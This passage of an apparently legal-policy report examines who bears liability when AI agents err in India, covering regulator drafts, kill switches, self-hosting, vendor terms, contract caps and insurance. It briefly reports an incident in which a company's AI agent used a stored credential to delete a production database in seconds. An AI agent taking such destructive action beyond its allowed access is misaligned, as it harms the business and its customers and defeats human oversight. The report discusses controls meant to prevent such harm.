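DSCI's criticism of kill switches also seems justified. The draft calls for ways to override, suspend or deactivate an AI model, "including kill-switch arrangements", but doesn't specify who should be able to use them, how fast they must work or how often a bank should test them. Those details determine whether the safeguard is effective for an agent. PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so a switch that relied on someone noticing the problem would have been useless. An approval step before a deletion would have worked better. A kill switch is more useful against slower harm, such as an agent that sends wrong repayment notices to thousands of borrowers over an afternoon, but the bank also needs a plan for those borrowers and for any payments already under way.

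Under the draft, banks should periodically review incidents and near misses, but they have no deadline for reporting an AI incident to the RBI. DSCI complains about the missing deadline, although a year earlier it had asked SEBI to require reports only above a threshold. The two positions are compatible if DSCI wants clear reporting of serious incidents and no reporting of minor ones.

In its response to the RBI, DSCI tried to change what the regulator expected of one industry. DSCI's October guide continues the argument about vendors but, as Business Standard reports it, only applies existing law, so it can't close the gaps DSCI found in the RBI's draft. A bank that follows the guide and carefully divides responsibility with its integrator and model provider is still accountable to the RBI for the whole outcome.

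### CERT-In's audits and TRAI's draft

CERT-In, India's national agency for responding to cyber security incidents, released version 1.0 of its AI Security Auditing Guidelines in November 2026. DSCI describes them as India's first structured framework for auditing AI systems for security, fairness, transparency and resilience. They sort systems into four risk tiers, set out nine core audit areas and add controls for generative and agentic AI. Companies should report AI incidents to CERT-In within six hours.

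The six-hour limit is already binding under CERT-In's April 2022 directions, issued under the IT Act, which require companies to report listed cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them or hearing about them. The list includes attacks on AI systems and suspicious activity affecting them. Booking a ticket for the wrong month is a business mistake, not a cyber incident. An agent using somebody else's password to delete a database would be much closer to a listed incident, even if no hacker was involved, and a company would be unwise to delay reporting it while debating whether it qualifies.

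A company may learn little about the cause in six hours. If the integrator holds the logs and the model provider is in California, the company may have to report before either replies. From May 2027, the same event could also require notices to the Data Protection Board and the people affected, and a payment firm would also have to inform the RBI. The company must meet these deadlines even when a supplier notices the problem first.

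The auditing guidelines may also expose AI that a company didn't know it was using, since an auditor can't assign a risk tier to an unlisted system. CERT-In had already advised organisations in May 2026 to keep an inventory of their AI, which addresses DSCI's warning about agents that enter through browsers and software updates. The RBI's draft goes further and would bar financial firms from using any model missing from their inventory.

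The telecom regulator, TRAI, has only draft guidelines so far. They propose that telecom companies classify AI systems by risk, adopt AI policies approved by their boards and report AI incidents. DSCI was collecting comments on the draft until 24 November 2026. Because the guidelines are not yet in force, an operator whose agent wrongly disconnects customers would not breach them, but it may have broken its contracts with those customers or its existing licence conditions.

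### How a regulator's text can become evidence in court

A customer who sues a company for negligence has to show what a reasonable company would have done, and a regulator's documents can help prove it. Suppose a bank's agent gives a borrower the wrong repayment date, and the bank can't stop the agent until the next morning. The borrower could use the RBI's guidance to show that banks knew about deactivation mechanisms and that their regulator expected them, and the bank would have to explain why it had none.

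The weight of such evidence depends on the text's status and on whom it covers. Breaking a binding rule is strong evidence of carelessness. Final guidance addressed to the company's own industry is also persuasive. A draft is weaker evidence because it shows that a precaution was known, but not that the regulator had settled on it. If the Pune travel company's customer relied on the RBI's guidance, the company could fairly reply that a travel agency needn't meet a bank's standards. That argument is less convincing for an inexpensive precaution such as a human override.

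A court should judge a company by what was reasonable when the loss happened. CERT-In's guidelines of November 2026 would therefore carry little weight in a dispute about an agent that deleted data in April, but they could matter a great deal if the same thing happened in 2027.

An audit in January may show that the travel company tested its agent carefully, but it can't show whether the company was still careful in June, when it gave the agent power to issue refunds. A fine from the Data Protection Board would not settle a negligence claim, because a court would normally make its own findings about what happened and the loss that resulted.

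The records that these texts require may be more valuable than the texts themselves. Under the RBI's draft, a bank should keep a retired model in its inventory, with documentation, for at least ten years. An injured customer could ask a court to order the bank to produce those documents. They might show that the bank had tested the agent and found no problem, or that the vendor had refused to explain a known weakness and the bank had used the agent anyway. In the second case, the bank could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

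## Does running the model yourself increase your liability?

According to Business Standard, DSCI argues in its guide that a company's hosting choices, meaning where an AI model runs and who operates it, either distribute liability along the value chain or concentrate it within the company. DSCI calls this the "central paradox of enterprise AI deployment". It says control over the architecture and the decision spaces would "eliminate your external liability shield" and probably make enterprises the "primary legal owners of both infrastructure and agent behaviour".

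*Self-hosting* means running a model on infrastructure the company controls instead of calling a vendor's service. The paradox seems to be that a company takes control of an agent to make it safer, and in doing so loses the suppliers it could have turned to when something went wrong. A "liability shield" could mean either protection against claims from people the agent harms or the ability to recover money from suppliers after paying those people. Self-hosting has little effect on the first, because a vendor's service never provided much of it. It does reduce the second, but suppliers' standard terms offer less of that than DSCI's wording suggests.

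### Four ways to run a model

The Pune travel company could obtain its booking agent in at least four ways. It could switch on an AI feature in software it already buys. It could build an agent that calls a model over a vendor's interface, or API. It could use a model that a cloud provider manages inside the company's own cloud account, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service. Or it could self-host an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Control is usually divided as follows:

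| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Who sets the agent's permissions | Who keeps the logs | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feature in bought software | The software vendor and its model supplier | The company, within the vendor's options | Mostly the vendor | The vendor, and the company if there is an off switch |
| Model called over a vendor's interface | The model provider | The company | The company for the agent's actions, the provider for calls to the model | Both |
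| Model managed in the company's cloud account | The model provider and the cloud provider | The company | The company, if it turns logging on | The company and the cloud provider |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The company | The company | The company | The company |

The company decides which databases the agent can open and whether it can spend money in all of the last three arrangements. Someone has to set these permissions wherever the model runs, because the model is only one part of the agent. The working document annexed to IMDA's discussion paper places permission to read, write or delete an organisation's data under the user organisation's control, but adds that the level of control depends on whether the organisation uses a custom or an off-the-shelf system. A company that builds its own agent on a vendor's model may therefore have nearly as much control over what the agent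 does as one that self-hosts.

If PocketOS had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the agent could still have found the stored token and deleted the database.

Self-hosting makes more difference to who can change or stop the model. IMDA's working document points out that a developer can cut off a customer that uses its API, but not one that has downloaded the weights. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic can end a customer's agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It can suspend access sooner over a security risk or a breach of its usage policy, or if providing the service would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. If the travel company's agent stopped while rebooking 200 stranded passengers, the travel company would bear the cost. Hosting the model itself would remove the risk of a provider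 cutting it off, but would also mean that no outside provider was watching for misuse.

### What suppliers promise

A company that leaves a hosted service may give up little protection from liability, as Anthropic's terms as of November 2026 show. Anthropic supplies its models and their outputs "as is" and does not warrant that they are accurate or error-free. The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it before use. The customer must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them, and is responsible for all activity under its account.

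If a customer has a valid claim, the terms limit Anthropic's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude indirect losses, lost profits, lost data and the cost of substitute goods or services. These limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent.

The main exception is an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's specified losses. Anthropic will defend a paying customer against a claim that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, and will pay the resulting judgment or approved settlement, with no cap. The promise doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's own data, from its modifications or from combining the service with other companies' technology. Almost every agent involves such a combination, so it could be hard to tell how far this exclusion applies. The indemnity covers only intellectual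 property claims, so it wouldn't cover a traveller's complaint about a ticket for the wrong month.

In return, the customer gives Anthropic an uncapped indemnity, so using a hosted service can add to a company's liabilities. The indemnity covers claims by outsiders over data the customer supplied, or over uses that break Anthropic's policies. If the travel company copied a publisher's guidebook into its agent's instructions and the publisher sued Anthropic, the travel company might have to pay for Anthropic's defence as well as its own.

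The terms would also be difficult to enforce from Pune. Chambers explains that the Indian Contract Act governs contracts involving AI, but a customer in India that accepts Anthropic's standard terms agrees to California law and a single arbitrator in San Francisco. *Governing AI Agents* lists cross-border disputes among the contested issues.

Vendors of finished software may offer similar protection. Linear's *Terms update summary June 2026* (2026) describes new terms for its project management software that took effect for existing customers on 11 July. Linear will defend customers against intellectual property claims, and the liability limits that used to protect only Linear now protect its customers too. The change to the limits reduces what a customer might owe Linear but doesn't increase what the customer can recover. Users could opt in to the new terms early by using certain AI features,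 so an employee who tried one might have changed the employer's terms.

A company that runs a model in its own cloud account may still have the developer's protection. Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification* quotes an announcement in which Anthropic promised its copyright indemnity to API customers from January 2024, and to customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock shortly afterwards. A company choosing this arrangement today would need to check the current terms of both the developer and the cloud provider, since either could contain the protection it wants.

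Open-weight licences give users even less protection. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that provides the work "as is" and makes users responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. Contributors are not liable for damages, including for negligence, unless the law requires it or they have agreed to it in writing. The licence contains no indemnity against intellectual property claims. Meta's community licence for its Llama 3.1 models requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the models.

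The Apache licence lets a company that redistributes a model sell its own warranty or indemnity with it. A buyer willing to pay can therefore get an open-weight model with a supplier's warranty or indemnity.

### Does the customer's claim change?

If the travel company replaces a vendor's model with a self-hosted one and the new agent makes the same mistake, the company has still broken its promise to the customer. Section 11 of the IT Act also still attributes the booking request to the company, wherever the system runs. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada responsible without learning how its chatbot worked.

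The choice of host also does not affect a broker's responsibility under SEBI's rule or a data fiduciary's under the data protection Act. JSA (2025), an Indian law firm, writes that the government's AI Governance Guidelines call for liability graded by function, risk and each company's role in the AI chain. Hosting can affect a company's role, but JSA's summary does not list it as a separate criterion.

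A vendor's disclaimer doesn't protect the travel company from its customer's claims either. As IMDA's paper explains, a contract ordinarily binds only its parties, and the traveller never agreed to Anthropic's terms or to an open-weight licence. The traveller could even sue the model's developer in negligence when the licence would prevent the travel company from doing so. The traveller would have to prove that a distant developer owed them a duty of care, which is usually difficult, and the Singapore group thought a disclaimer might narrow that duty.

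Disclaimers don't always work even against the people who see them. *Managing liability in agentic AI deployment*, by the Malaysian law firm HHQ, mentions a ruling that held Google liable for inaccurate AI search summaries despite Google's warning about accuracy. But Google was dealing directly with the public, so its position is closer to the travel company's than to that of a developer selling to other businesses.

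DSCI's claim is stronger in negligence. A company that runs its own model has to secure the servers, install security updates and test new versions, and it can be careless in any of these tasks. If an attacker steals passengers' health details because the company left a known flaw unfixed for six months, the company can't argue that a vendor should have fixed it. Some members of the Singapore group also suggested that control could help establish a duty of care. They reasoned that whoever controls where, when and how an agent is used ought to have its potential victims in mind.

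Self-hosting may also leave the injured person with fewer companies to sue. When a vendor stores sensitive data, both the vendor and the travel company could be liable for negligent security under section 43A of the IT Act. When the travel company stores the data on its own servers, it may be the only possible defendant. Its liability to the traveller would often be the same in both cases, but with self-hosting it would have no vendor to share the cost.

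IMDA's working document adds that a user organisation can also count as a platform or system provider if it develops its own agents. That could mean more responsibility, but the extra role comes from building the agent, so the travel company would have that role even if its agent relied on a vendor's model.

### How much recourse does self-hosting cost?

The law firm Bristows asks in its *Spotlight on Agentic AI* what redress a business has against its AI supplier when a customer support agent can issue refunds, order replacements and change account details. Under terms like Anthropic's, the business has very little.

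Suppose the travel company pays a model provider ₹40,000 a month. Over a year, its agent books the wrong month for 400 customers, and the company has to pay each of them ₹18,000, or ₹72 lakh (₹7.2 million) in total. Under a cap of 12 months' fees, it could recover at most ₹4.8 lakh, one-fifteenth of the loss. It would probably recover less, because the provider never promised accurate outputs and would argue that payments to customers are an indirect loss. The travel company would also have to decide whether ₹4.8 lakh was worth an arbitration in San Francisco.

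If the company had self-hosted a model under the Apache licence, it would have recovered nothing from the developer, so by switching it would have given up at most ₹4.8 lakh in compensation. DSCI is right that taking control can eliminate the shield, but in this example the shield covered less than 7 per cent of the loss. A large bank that has negotiated better terms with its model provider would have more to lose by switching.

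A company that hosts its own model can still use suppliers. Mayer Brown (2026), an international law firm, distinguishes a do-it-yourself approach from outsourcing and from hiring a systems integrator, and describes integrators that design, build and operate agents for their clients. It lists performance standards, liability and planning for the end of the relationship among the issues for those contracts. An integrator could install an open-weight model on the travel company's servers and promise that the agent will pass dates correctly to every connected tool. If the agent didn't, the travel company would have a claim against the integrator, even though the travel company owned the hardware and the model's developer had disclaimed everything.

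DSCI's claim is too broad if it treats owning the infrastructure as the deciding factor, because recourse depends on who made a promise, what they promised and whether they can pay. A self-hosting company with a good integration contract may have more recourse than one that accepted a model provider's standard terms.

### What extra control is worth

Preventing a loss is often worth more than a right to recover part of it. In the example, 27 wrong bookings cost ₹4.86 lakh, slightly more than the maximum the model provider would owe. If self-hosting prevented 27 of the 400 errors, it would make up for losing the right to claim from the provider, leaving aside the cost of running the model. But if the company replaced a strong commercial model with a weaker one that made 100 more errors, it would lose another ₹18 lakh and have no claim against the developer.

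A company that hosts its own model can keep using a version it has tested, whereas a vendor may change or withdraw a model on its own schedule. Self-hosting can also mean that one fewer outside company receives passport scans, though not every vendor would train on them. Anthropic's terms, for example, prohibit it from training models on its commercial customers' content.

But many of the most useful precautions don't require self-hosting. With any model, the travel company can require confirmation before payment, limit each purchase to ₹20,000 and make the agent write out the month. A company that self-hosts but skips these steps has taken on more work without dealing with the most obvious risk. If it has one overworked engineer and no way to monitor the model at night, a court might even see the decision to self-host as careless.

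Control also affects what the company can prove. If it keeps the model's files, its settings and the original request, an expert can repeat the 5 November booking a thousand times and count how often the model writes "5/11". With a vendor's service, the expert can do this only while the vendor still offers the same version. The results might show that the model almost never makes this mistake, which would support the company's argument that it chose carefully. They might instead show an error in one booking in 20, which ordinary testing should have revealed.

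Good records can also count against the company. A log might contain three earlier complaints about swapped dates, none of which were investigated. A company that deleted its logs to avoid this would struggle to explain the gap, because with a self-hosted model nobody else could be expected to know what happened.

### When should changing a model shift responsibility?

Hosting and modification are separate decisions. A company can self-host a model without changing it, and some vendors let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the vendor's servers. DSCI's reported wording combines hosting, ownership and control, but a company that changes how a model behaves is more closely connected to a resulting error than one that only hosts it.

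Suppose the travel company fine-tunes an open-weight model on 50,000 old conversations so that it writes like the company's staff. The staff always wrote dates in the form "5/11", and the agent copies them. The company chose the training data and could have noticed the habit, but the developer could not have known about it. IMDA's working document lists fine-tuning among the things outside a model developer's control. Responsibility for this error should therefore move to the company, or to the integrator if the integrator chose the conversations and did the training.

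Liability shouldn't shift just because the company changed the model. If the original model already wrote ambiguous dates and the company had only fine-tuned it to greet customers in Marathi, the fine-tuning would not have caused the wrong ticket. The Consumer Protection Act already draws a similar distinction for sellers that alter a product. Anthropic's indemnity is also proportionate, excluding claims only "to the extent" that they arise from a customer's modifications.

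This kind of causal test is fairer than a rule that any modification makes the modifier responsible for everything. A blanket rule would let developers escape liability easily, because most serious users adapt a model in some way. It would also discourage useful changes. A company that trains a model to ask for confirmation more often has made it safer, and shouldn't become liable for every other flaw in the model. The argument for a blanket rule is that it is much easier to apply, since a court may struggle to separate the effects of the original training from those of the fine-tuning.

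The self-hosting company can make that task easier by keeping an unmodified copy of the model. If both versions write "5/11" equally often, the fine-tuning probably didn't cause the error. If only the modified version makes the error, the company will find it hard to blame the developer. The comparison is less decisive when a change has broad side effects, such as training that makes a model ask fewer questions in every situation.

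What the developer knew should also matter. The Singapore group discussed having model developers disclose the limits of their safeguards and any worrying behaviour that emerges in training, so that companies further along the chain can take precautions. If a developer warned that its model often misread dates and the travel company ignored the warning, there would be a strong case for holding the travel company responsible. If the developer knew about the problem and kept quiet, the travel company's fine-tuning would be a poor reason to excuse the developer. Even then, the Apache licence might leave the travel company with no way to recover its loss.

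## How do contracts and insurance decide who finally pays?

A company that has paid for an agent's mistake can usually pass the cost to a supplier only if their contract allows it. Poovayya & Co. write in Legal60 that liability between an agent's developer and its deployer will depend mainly on their agreement. Business Standard's report on DSCI's guide doesn't mention insurance or any particular contract terms, although contracts are the obvious way to allocate liability as DSCI wants.

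In an invented example, a retailer lets an AI agent refund customers who return goods. An integrator built the agent on a model provider's model, and the retailer has a contract with each company. One Friday evening, the integrator installs an update that removes a check on whether the goods have reached the warehouse. The model provider has also changed its model without giving the notice it promised, and the new version accepts customers' claims more readily. The retailer has switched off its daily refund limit for a festival sale. By Monday morning, the agent has issued 10,000 wrong refunds averaging ₹5,000 each, a total of ₹5 crore (₹50 million).

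### Warranties and indemnities

A *warranty* is a promise about a product or service, such as that the agent will refund an item only after the warehouse has scanned it. If the integrator breaks that promise, the retailer can claim compensation under section 73 of the Contract Act. Some of the section's illustrations involve a buyer who had to compensate someone else.

In one example, a builder knows that the buyer of a house has promised to let it to a tenant. The house falls down because of bad work, and the builder must pay for the rebuilding, the lost rent and the compensation the buyer owes the tenant. In another, a manufacturer fails to deliver a machine and doesn't know that the buyer needed it to perform a contract with someone else. The manufacturer owes the extra cost of a replacement machine, but not the compensation the buyer paid under the other contract. The Pune travel company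 should therefore record in its contract with the integrator that the agent will sell non-refundable tickets to travellers.

If a seller warrants the quality of its goods and a buyer resells them with a similar warranty, the seller must reimburse the buyer for compensation it then has to pay. The buyer can recover its loss this way only if the two promises match. The travel company promises its customer a seat on a particular date, but its integrator may have promised only to take reasonable care. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI liability* explains that under UK law, a supplier can meet that standard by showing that it developed the agent carefully, even if the agent's conduct was inaccurate. Under such a contract, the travel company would owe its customer compensation even if it had not been careless, but could recover the money only by proving that the integrator had been careless.

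An *indemnity* can avoid that problem, because a supplier can promise to cover a loss even if it broke no other promise. Section 124 of the Contract Act defines an indemnity as a promise to save someone from loss caused by the conduct of the promisor "or by the conduct of any other person". An AI agent isn't a person, so a promise to cover "the agent's conduct" doesn't clearly fit the definition. The promise may still be enforceable, because the Bombay High Court held in 1942 that the Act does not contain the whole law of indemnity. But a careful buyer would have the integrator agree to treat the agent's actions as the integrator's own.

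Under Section 125, a company with an indemnity can recover from the promisor the damages it has to pay when somebody sues it, its legal costs and any settlement. It can recover costs and settlements only if the promisor authorised what it did, or if it acted as prudently as it would have without the indemnity and did not go against the promisor's orders. If the travel company settled an ₹18,000 claim for ₹50,000 to avoid bad publicity, the integrator could object to paying the whole amount.

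Section 125 doesn't cover the retailer's loss, however, because the retailer has lost its own money and nobody has sued it. Standard indemnities are little help either, because they rarely cover what an agent does, according to Clifford Chance. The retailer needs a clause that expressly covers its own losses from wrong payments.

### Caps and excluded losses

Even a good warranty or indemnity may be worth little if the contract has a low liability cap, and Indian courts normally enforce caps. In *Bharathi Knitting Company v DHL Worldwide Express Courier* (1996), the Supreme Court limited a customer's recovery to the courier's cap of US$100, although the customer claimed far larger losses.

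In *Commercial law monologues*, the senior advocate Pachnanda concludes that a clause capping compensation, or excluding it for specified breaches, is ordinarily valid in India. A clause that removes all liability for every breach is much more doubtful. Section 28 of the Contract Act voids an agreement to the extent that it absolutely prevents a party from enforcing its contractual rights in the ordinary courts, although the parties may agree to arbitration. Pachnanda adds that the Supreme Court has not yet explored the boundary between these two kinds of clause, and that some High Court decisions have confused them.

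In *C & C Constructions Ltd. versus IRCON International Ltd* (Oka, 2025), the Supreme Court left open whether a clause barring damages for client-caused delays is valid under section 28, because the contractor had not raised the point in the lower courts. The contractor, which was building road bridges in Rajasthan, claimed ₹44.11 crore after its client caused delays. The contract allowed extra time for such delays, but no damages. The court rejected the claim because the contractor had repeatedly asked for extra time under that clause and had promised in writing to claim nothing except price escalation.

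The case shows why a company should be careful about what it agrees to in writing after an incident. If the retailer accepts three months of free service from the integrator and emails back a promise to make no further claim, that email could end a claim worth far more than the service.

A small company might also argue that a cap is unfair. Mondaq's *Limitation of Liability Clauses in Indian Contracts* reports that courts examine whether such clauses are fair, reasonable and consistent with public policy. KNA LLP's *Section 73's Shadow* describes a way to challenge an exclusion imposed by an economically dominant party, but notes that the principle does not apply to deals between businesses with roughly equal bargaining power. A retailer that could have chosen another model provider would find it hard to argue that it had no choice. These arguments under Indian law may not be available if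 foreign law governs the contract, as it does under Anthropic's standard terms.

Section 28 protects the retailer more clearly against a short deadline for suing. For example, a clause requiring the retailer to sue within six months of a wrong refund would be void to the extent that it shortened the time the law allows.

Contracts also commonly exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses. According to the law firm CMS, Indian statutes do not define consequential loss, and courts assess it under section 73's rule on remote loss. The retailer has a good argument that its loss is direct, because wrong refunds are the most natural result of a faulty refund agent. The integrator might answer that the money is lost revenue, which many contracts exclude by name. Clifford Chance notes that the usual list of exclusions, including lost profits and lost data, closely matches the harm agents are likely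 to cause. The two companies can prevent this dispute by listing wrong refunds, replacement purchases and payments to customers as direct losses in the contract.

### When software acts instead of advising

Many of these terms were written for software that only gave advice, where a warning to check each output is reasonable. If a program recommends 10,000 refunds, a clerk can look through the list and notice that none of the goods has arrived. But when an agent pays the refunds itself, the customer relies on the output before anyone can check it. Clifford Chance warns that disclaimers about outputs now extend to agents' actions, and that the customer may bear the loss even if it configured the agent correctly.

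Liability caps tied to fees also made more sense for software that couldn't act on its own. The retailer might pay ₹10 lakh a year for either a program that analyses refunds or an agent that issues them, but only the agent can spend the retailer's money. Traditional performance targets have a similar weakness. The agent would have met a target of 99.9 per cent availability during the weekend of wrong refunds, since it was working the whole time.

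A contract for an agent should therefore limit what the agent may do. The retailer's contract could allow refunds of up to ₹10,000 each and ₹25 lakh a day, and require a person's approval above either amount. It should also specify who builds these limits and in which system. If the integrator promised to build them into the payment system and the agent exceeds one, the retailer can prove a breach without showing why the model acted as it did.

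The retailer also needs the right to see the agent's logs, suspend the agent and get the supplier's help in an investigation. Clifford Chance finds that older contracts often contain none of these rights. The contract could require the supplier to pay, for example, ₹2 lakh for each day it delays handing over the logs. Under section 74 of the Contract Act, the retailer could claim reasonable compensation up to that amount without proving an actual loss, which is useful because the loss from a missing log is hard to measure. But it might not receive the full amount, because the Supreme Court decided in *Fateh Chand v Balkishan Dass* that courts will enforce only what is reasonable (Corporate Professionals, 2025).

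A fixed payment also limits how much a party can recover. If the contract set compensation at ₹1,000 for every wrong refund, the retailer would recover at most one-fifth of its average loss, even without a separate liability cap.

Contract terms on notice of model changes also matter more for agents. A useful clause would require the provider to give perhaps 30 days' notice and keep the old version available in the meantime, so that the integrator could test the new one on past refund requests. It would also need to cover changes to the instructions and filters around the model, because these can alter what an agent does too. Notice also places a burden on the company that receives it, since a retailer that ignored a month's warning would deserve more of the blame than one that received none.

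Customers have obligations too. Section 67 of the Contract Act excuses a party's failure to perform if the other side caused it by refusing to provide reasonable facilities. In the Act's illustration, a homeowner refuses to show a repairer which parts of the house need work. A retailer that refused to give its integrator a test account could lose a claim over a fault that testing would have revealed.

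Many companies can't negotiate any of this. Clifford Chance thinks AI-specific warranties, wider indemnities and higher caps may be possible for expensive or custom-built agents, but perhaps not for off-the-shelf tools. A small retailer using a standard product may have to rely on its own spending limits and human approvals instead.

### Why these contracts don't bind an injured customer

Under the rule of *privity*, a contract binds only its parties, and outsiders cannot enforce it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *M.C. Chacko vs State Bank Of Travancore, Trivandrum* (Shah, 1969). A father had guaranteed an overdraft, and under a later family deed his son was to bear the debt. The bank that was owed the money could not enforce the deed against the son because the bank was not a party to it.

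An agreement between vendors about who will bear a loss works in the same way. If the integrator promised the travel company that it would pay for every wrong ticket, the traveller ordinarily couldn't sue on that promise. The travel company also couldn't send the traveller to the integrator or limit the traveller's claim to the integrator's liability cap. Section 132 of the Contract Act applies similar logic to debts. Two people who owe the same debt may agree between themselves that one will pay only if the other defaults, but the creditor can still pursue either of them.

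A Supreme Court passage that Tax Management India reproduces lists trusts, family arrangements and assignments as exceptions. The travel company could, for example, assign its claim against the integrator to the traveller as part of a settlement, although the integrator's cap would still apply. Under an older Calcutta decision, excerpted on Indian Kanoon, a party can also create a direct obligation by its own conduct or acknowledgement. An integrator that emailed travellers promising to pay them might therefore have to do so.

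The travel company has no contract with the maker of the search tool, so it can't claim from that company for breach. Section 69 of the Contract Act offers a possible alternative. Under that section, a person who pays money that someone else was legally bound to pay is entitled to reimbursement if they had an interest in its being paid. If the tool's maker was liable to the traveller and the travel company paid the whole claim, the travel company could try to recover the maker's part. It would first have to prove that the maker owed the traveller anything, which would be difficult.

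### Who pays for the ₹5 crore of refunds?

Suppose the retailer claims against both suppliers, and a tribunal finds the integrator 60 per cent at fault, the model provider 10 per cent and the retailer itself 30 per cent. Both suppliers have broken their contracts, and neither contract excludes this type of loss. The integrator's cap is ₹80 lakh (₹8 million) and the model provider's is ₹10 lakh. The last column of the table shows the result if the integrator's cap does not apply to refunds issued without a warehouse scan.

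| Company | Share of fault | Share of the loss | Cap | Amount it bears | Amount it bears with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | 60% | ₹3 crore | ₹80 lakh | ₹80 lakh | ₹3 crore |
| Model provider | 10% | ₹50 lakh | ₹10 lakh | ₹10 lakh | ₹10 lakh |
| Retailer | 30% | ₹1.5 crore | None | ₹4.1 crore | ₹1.9 crore |

With both caps in place, the retailer recovers ₹90 lakh and bears ₹4.1 crore, or 82 per cent of the loss, although it was only 30 per cent at fault. The exception to the integrator's cap raises the recovery to ₹3.1 crore and cuts the retailer's share to 38 per cent. The integrator would then owe nearly four times its original maximum, so it might ask for a higher fee or refuse the exception. A small integrator might be unable to pay.

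The calculation assumes that the tribunal divides the loss by fault. The Contract Act has no general rule for doing so. Under section 43, people who make a joint promise contribute equally unless they have agreed otherwise. The companies could write proportionate shares into their contracts. Without such a clause, a tribunal might decide that the integrator's update caused the entire loss, or that the retailer would have avoided it by keeping its daily limit.

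While the original caps apply, the exact shares of fault hardly matter. The integrator reaches its cap at 16 per cent of the fault and the model provider at 2 per cent, so everyone pays the same whether experts find the integrator 30 or 60 per cent at fault. Once the exception removes the integrator's cap, each percentage point of fault adds ₹5 lakh to what it pays, so evidence about fault becomes much more valuable.

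The retailer might also recover some money from its customers. Section 72 of the Contract Act requires a person who has received money by mistake to return it, and a customer who kept both the goods and the refund would have little defence. Chasing 10,000 people for about ₹5,000 each is expensive, but the retailer could start with those who still shop with it. If it recovered ₹1 crore, the remaining loss would be ₹4 crore. Under the original caps, the suppliers would still owe ₹90 lakh, so the retailer would keep the full benefit of the ₹1 crore and bear ₹3.1 crore. With the exception, the integrator's share would fall to ₹2.4 crore, so the retailer would be only ₹40 lakh better off.

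The suppliers could insist that the retailer try, since section 73 takes account of what a claimant could have done to limit the loss. For the same reason, a retailer that discovered the problem on Saturday but left the agent running until Monday might recover nothing for Sunday's refunds.

The daily limit would have helped the retailer more than the exception. With a limit of ₹25 lakh a day, the agent could have paid out at most ₹50 lakh on Saturday and Sunday, plus whatever remained of Friday's allowance. Even if the retailer had recovered none of that money, it would have lost less than half of the ₹1.9 crore it bears under the better contract.

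### What does insurance cover?

Common types of business insurance are poorly suited to covering the retailer's remaining loss. General liability policies mainly cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. Professional indemnity policies cover claims by clients over faulty services, and no client has made a claim against the retailer. Cyber policies usually cover attacks, data breaches and some system failures, while crime policies cover theft and fraud. If an agent pays the wrong people without any intruder or thief being involved, the loss could fall outside all of these policies. The retailer would need policy wording that covers its own financial loss from an automated mistake.

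The integrator's professional indemnity insurance looks more promising, since such policies are meant to cover clients' claims over faulty work. But the insurer pays only what the integrator legally owes, which is ₹80 lakh under the original cap. A retailer could propose raising the cap to match the policy's limit. If the integrator had ₹5 crore of cover, its ₹3 crore share would fall within both the new cap and the policy limit. The parties should check the policy first, because many policies exclude liability that a company has only because it accepted it in a contract.

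The caps also limit what the retailer's insurer can recover. An insurer that pays a claim can normally pursue whoever caused the loss, but it takes over only the rights the retailer had. If the retailer could have recovered only ₹90 lakh from its suppliers, its insurer can recover no more than that.

In the United States, new standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. They come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts policy wording for insurers. One form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. Another, CG 40 48, removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. Both are optional additions to general liability policies, so their existence doesn't show how many insurers use them.

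These exclusions would make little difference to an American version of the refund case, because general liability insurance would not ordinarily pay for mistaken refunds. They matter more when an agent orders a meal that makes someone ill. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies such as professional liability, which cover financial loss. An integrator whose policy contained this exclusion might have to pay the retailer's claim itself.

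Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured against poor performance by AI models since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's of London insurers for losses from AI errors. Such cover depends on a measurable standard, because an insurer can price a promise that an agent will make fewer than five errors in 1,000 refunds more easily than a promise that it will behave sensibly.

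Indian insurers use their own policy wording under the rules of the insurance regulator, IRDAI, so the ISO forms do not apply automatically in India. There is little public evidence of how Indian policies treat AI agents, and none that Indian insurers have adopted the American exclusions. The exclusions could still affect Indian policies indirectly, because Indian insurers pass part of their larger risks to foreign reinsurers, which may ask for similar terms.

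If an Indian policy doesn't mention AI, whether it covers an agent's mistake depends on its ordinary wording. A company should ask its insurer for a written answer before it gives an agent access to money. The company should also disclose what the agent can do, since an insurer may refuse a claim if the customer concealed a fact that mattered to the risk. A retailer whose agent approves refunds would have a serious problem if its proposal form described them as "approved by staff".

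### What records does a company need?

To recover money from the integrator, the retailer has to prove what the integrator promised, how it broke that promise, and how much of the loss the breach caused. The retailer should start by keeping the signed contract and every later change to it. Online terms can change without a signature, so it also needs a dated copy of the version in force on the weekend of the refunds.

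The most useful evidence of a breach would be a timeline. Suppose the integrator's records show that it installed the update at 6.10 pm on Friday, and the agent's logs show that it checked the warehouse before every refund until 6.09 pm and never afterwards. That would be strong evidence against the integrator, even if nobody could explain the model's reasoning. The retailer should keep the instructions and permissions in force at the time, each request the agent made to another system and the reply, and the version of the model. To support its claim against the model provider, the retailer also needs to know when the model version changed and whether any notice arrived.

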